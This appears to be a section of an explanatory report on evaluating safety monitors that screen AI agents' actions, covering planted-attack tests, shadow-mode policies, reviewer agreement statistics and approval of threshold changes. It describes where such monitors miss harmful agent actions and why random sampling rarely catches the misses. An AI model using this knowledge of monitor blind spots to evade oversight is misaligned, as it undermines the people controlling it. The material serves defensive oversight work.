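Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. A planted test measures only how the monitor handles the kinds of harm that the test's designers thought of. It doesn't measure how often harm occurs, so a team that wants the number of misses per million actions needs a base rate from another source.

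A test that plants only obvious attacks can also hide a weakness, because a monitor that merely reacts to alarming words could do well on it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on whether an agent should go ahead with a proposed action, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. A simple keyword rule, written after looking at the test, agreed with human labels more often than eight of the ten models. But many of the 156 scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently, and the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Each planted action should therefore be paired with a harmless action that closely resembles it.

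Pochampally also found that asking the same question in equivalent ways changed how often a model chose to act, by 4 percentage points for the least affected model and 52.5 for the most affected. A planted action should therefore reach the monitor in the same form as a real one. Ideally, the agent issues it in an isolated copy of the system, so that exemptions and allow-rules apply and a miss does no damage. Teams can also plant actions to test human reviewers, as Anthropic did in its study of 1,053 testers.

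### Running a stricter policy in parallel

A team can also run a second, stricter policy on the same live actions while the current policy still makes every decision. The software records what the stricter policy would have done, and reviewers examine the actions that only it would have blocked. Users notice nothing, but running the second policy takes extra computing.

Companies already use this method for related systems. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes one that Uber uses to check what customers ask its AI agents and what the agents reply, but not the agents' actions in between. Each new policy first runs in this "shadow mode" on a sample of live traffic, and the team looks at where it disagrees with the active policy.

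Pal and colleagues stress that the rate at which two policies disagree is not an error rate. Either policy may be wrong when they disagree, and both may be wrong when they agree. Claude Code's two stages are an example, since the fast filter is effectively a stricter policy. In the example above, the filter and the final decision disagree on 81,000 actions, or about 8%. Only about 10 of those are misses, and the rest are mistakes by the filter. Counting every disagreement as a miss would overstate the number of misses several thousand times, and would still leave out the 7 harmful actions that the filter itself allowed.

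To get an error rate, someone has to decide which policy was right. At Uber, a stronger language model judges each interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then examine the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. Reviewers need that sample because both models may make the same mistake, but random sampling is unlikely to catch rare errors. If reviewers checked a random 500 of the 915,000 actions that Claude Code's fast filter allowed, they would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of the 7 misses.

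A parallel policy also can't show what would have happened after a block. If the stricter policy had stopped a command, the agent might have found a safer route, or it might have retried five times and been blocked each time. To learn how much a stricter policy would disrupt users, a team has to let it block actions for a small group first. Uber does something similar after shadow mode, using a limited rollout that it can reverse.

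### When reviewers disagree about what is harmful

All of these methods need someone to decide which actions are harmful, and reviewers often disagree. Turan had three simulated reviewers label the 125 agent actions from the fatigue model described earlier. They were language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

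kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed about 71% of the time, not 52%.

The number was not measured on people, and it applies to actions that Turan chose partly because they were hard to judge. Much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The cautious reviewer agreed fairly well with the compliance reviewer, at 0.71, but less with the pragmatic one, at only 0.42.

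Studies with people have produced similar and much higher values. Three computer-science students who labeled whether the agent in Pochampally's scenarios should act or hold back reached 0.54 on a closely related measure. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people reached 0.55 on borderline prompts that a safety model had misjudged. Two experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reached about 0.75 on 40 borderline outputs from phone agents, and in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts with detailed guidelines reached 0.82 when marking harmful steps. Training and written rules probably help, but the tasks also differed in difficulty. A team that reviews actions just below a threshold is reviewing borderline cases, so it should expect a fair amount of disagreement.

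Disagreement among reviewers can change the decision about a threshold. Suppose three people review 1,000 actions that scored just below it. All three call 4 of them harmful, at least two call 9 harmful, and at least one calls 16 harmful. The harmful share is then 0.4%, 0.9% or 1.6%, depending on how many reviewers must agree. If the cost rule is to block above 1%, the team would leave the threshold alone under the first two figures and lower it under the third. The team should report all three figures and discuss the disputed cases before it looks at what the figures imply for the threshold.

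*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents handle risk, already does part of this. It kept each annotator's label separate from the final label. It also dropped eight of its 251 items because they had no clear answer; in four of them, the user's request was unclear. Dropping them is reasonable for a benchmark, but a team measuring its own monitor should keep such cases and count them as disputed, because the monitor has to decide on them too. When the dispute is about what the user wanted, the team can sometimes ask the user.

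Reviewers' mistakes matter even more in a random sample. If a reviewer mislabels 1 in 200 harmless actions as harmful, a sample of 59,000 would produce about 295 false reports of harm and one harmful action that the monitor missed. A second reviewer should therefore check every action that the first calls harmful. If the second made independent mistakes at the same rate, only one or two of the false reports would remain.

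### Recording and approving a change

Measuring the effect of a change is much easier than measuring the total number of misses, because the team only has to examine the actions that the change affects. Suppose a monitor blocks actions that score 0.6 or more, and the team wants to raise the threshold to 0.7. Over a month, 300 actions score between the two. The team reviews all 300 and finds 2 harmful, so the new threshold would have prevented 298 mistaken blocks and let through 2 more harmful actions, or 149 mistaken blocks prevented for each additional harmful action let through. If a missed harm costs $5,000, the cost rule favors the change when a mistaken block costs $50, but not when it costs 50 cents.

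The table shows what a record of this change could contain.

| What to record | Invented example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new threshold | 0.6 and 0.7 | Guidance for banks; Uber keeps versions of its policies |
| Reason | The monitor often blocked routine deployments | Guidance for banks |
| Mistaken blocks before and after | 500 a month and 202 a month | Banks and Uber track similar figures |
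| Misses before and after | 60 and 75 of the same 500 planted actions | Anthropic and Apollo ran such a test; requiring it for every change is a proposal |
| Actions that the change newly allows | 300 reviewed, 2 harmful | Proposal, adapted from below-threshold testing |
| Who proposed, measured and approved it | Three different people | Guidance for banks requires senior approval; using three people is a proposal |

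CBUAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, says that banks should limit access to their monitoring systems, test them before and after each change, and have senior managers or compliance officers approve changes. HKMA describes a bank where a committee approves changes based on a yearly report and records its reasons. Most of the banks it reviewed also set a schedule for re-examining their settings, usually every 12 to 24 months. An agent monitor needs more frequent reviews because a vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year.

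The team should measure again after the change because, as Gao found, a threshold may behave differently on new tasks. It should also write "unknown" where it has too little data. Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting one monitor's threshold, too few for a 5% or even a 10% limit on false alarms. The procedure set no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao did not count this as a false alarm rate of zero.

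A person who gains from fewer blocks should not approve a change to the monitor or choose the evidence for it. According to FinCEN, U.S. Bank's regulator objected in 2010 that the employee who had validated the monitoring software was also responsible for running it. The bank still let the software's manager prepare the validations into 2013. Uber separates these roles more strictly. The tool that proposes policy changes can't alter the labels or approve its own proposals, and an independent person must review each change before it takes effect.

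The evidence for this separation is cases like U.S. Bank's, where its absence did harm. Pal and colleagues don't compare error rates with and without independent approval. A security team that gets blamed only for misses should not make the decision alone either. A manager responsible for both the engineers' lost time and the damage from harmful actions is probably the best person to approve a change. In a small company with no such person, the owner could set the highest acceptable number of missed planted actions before running the test, so that a bad result is harder to explain away.
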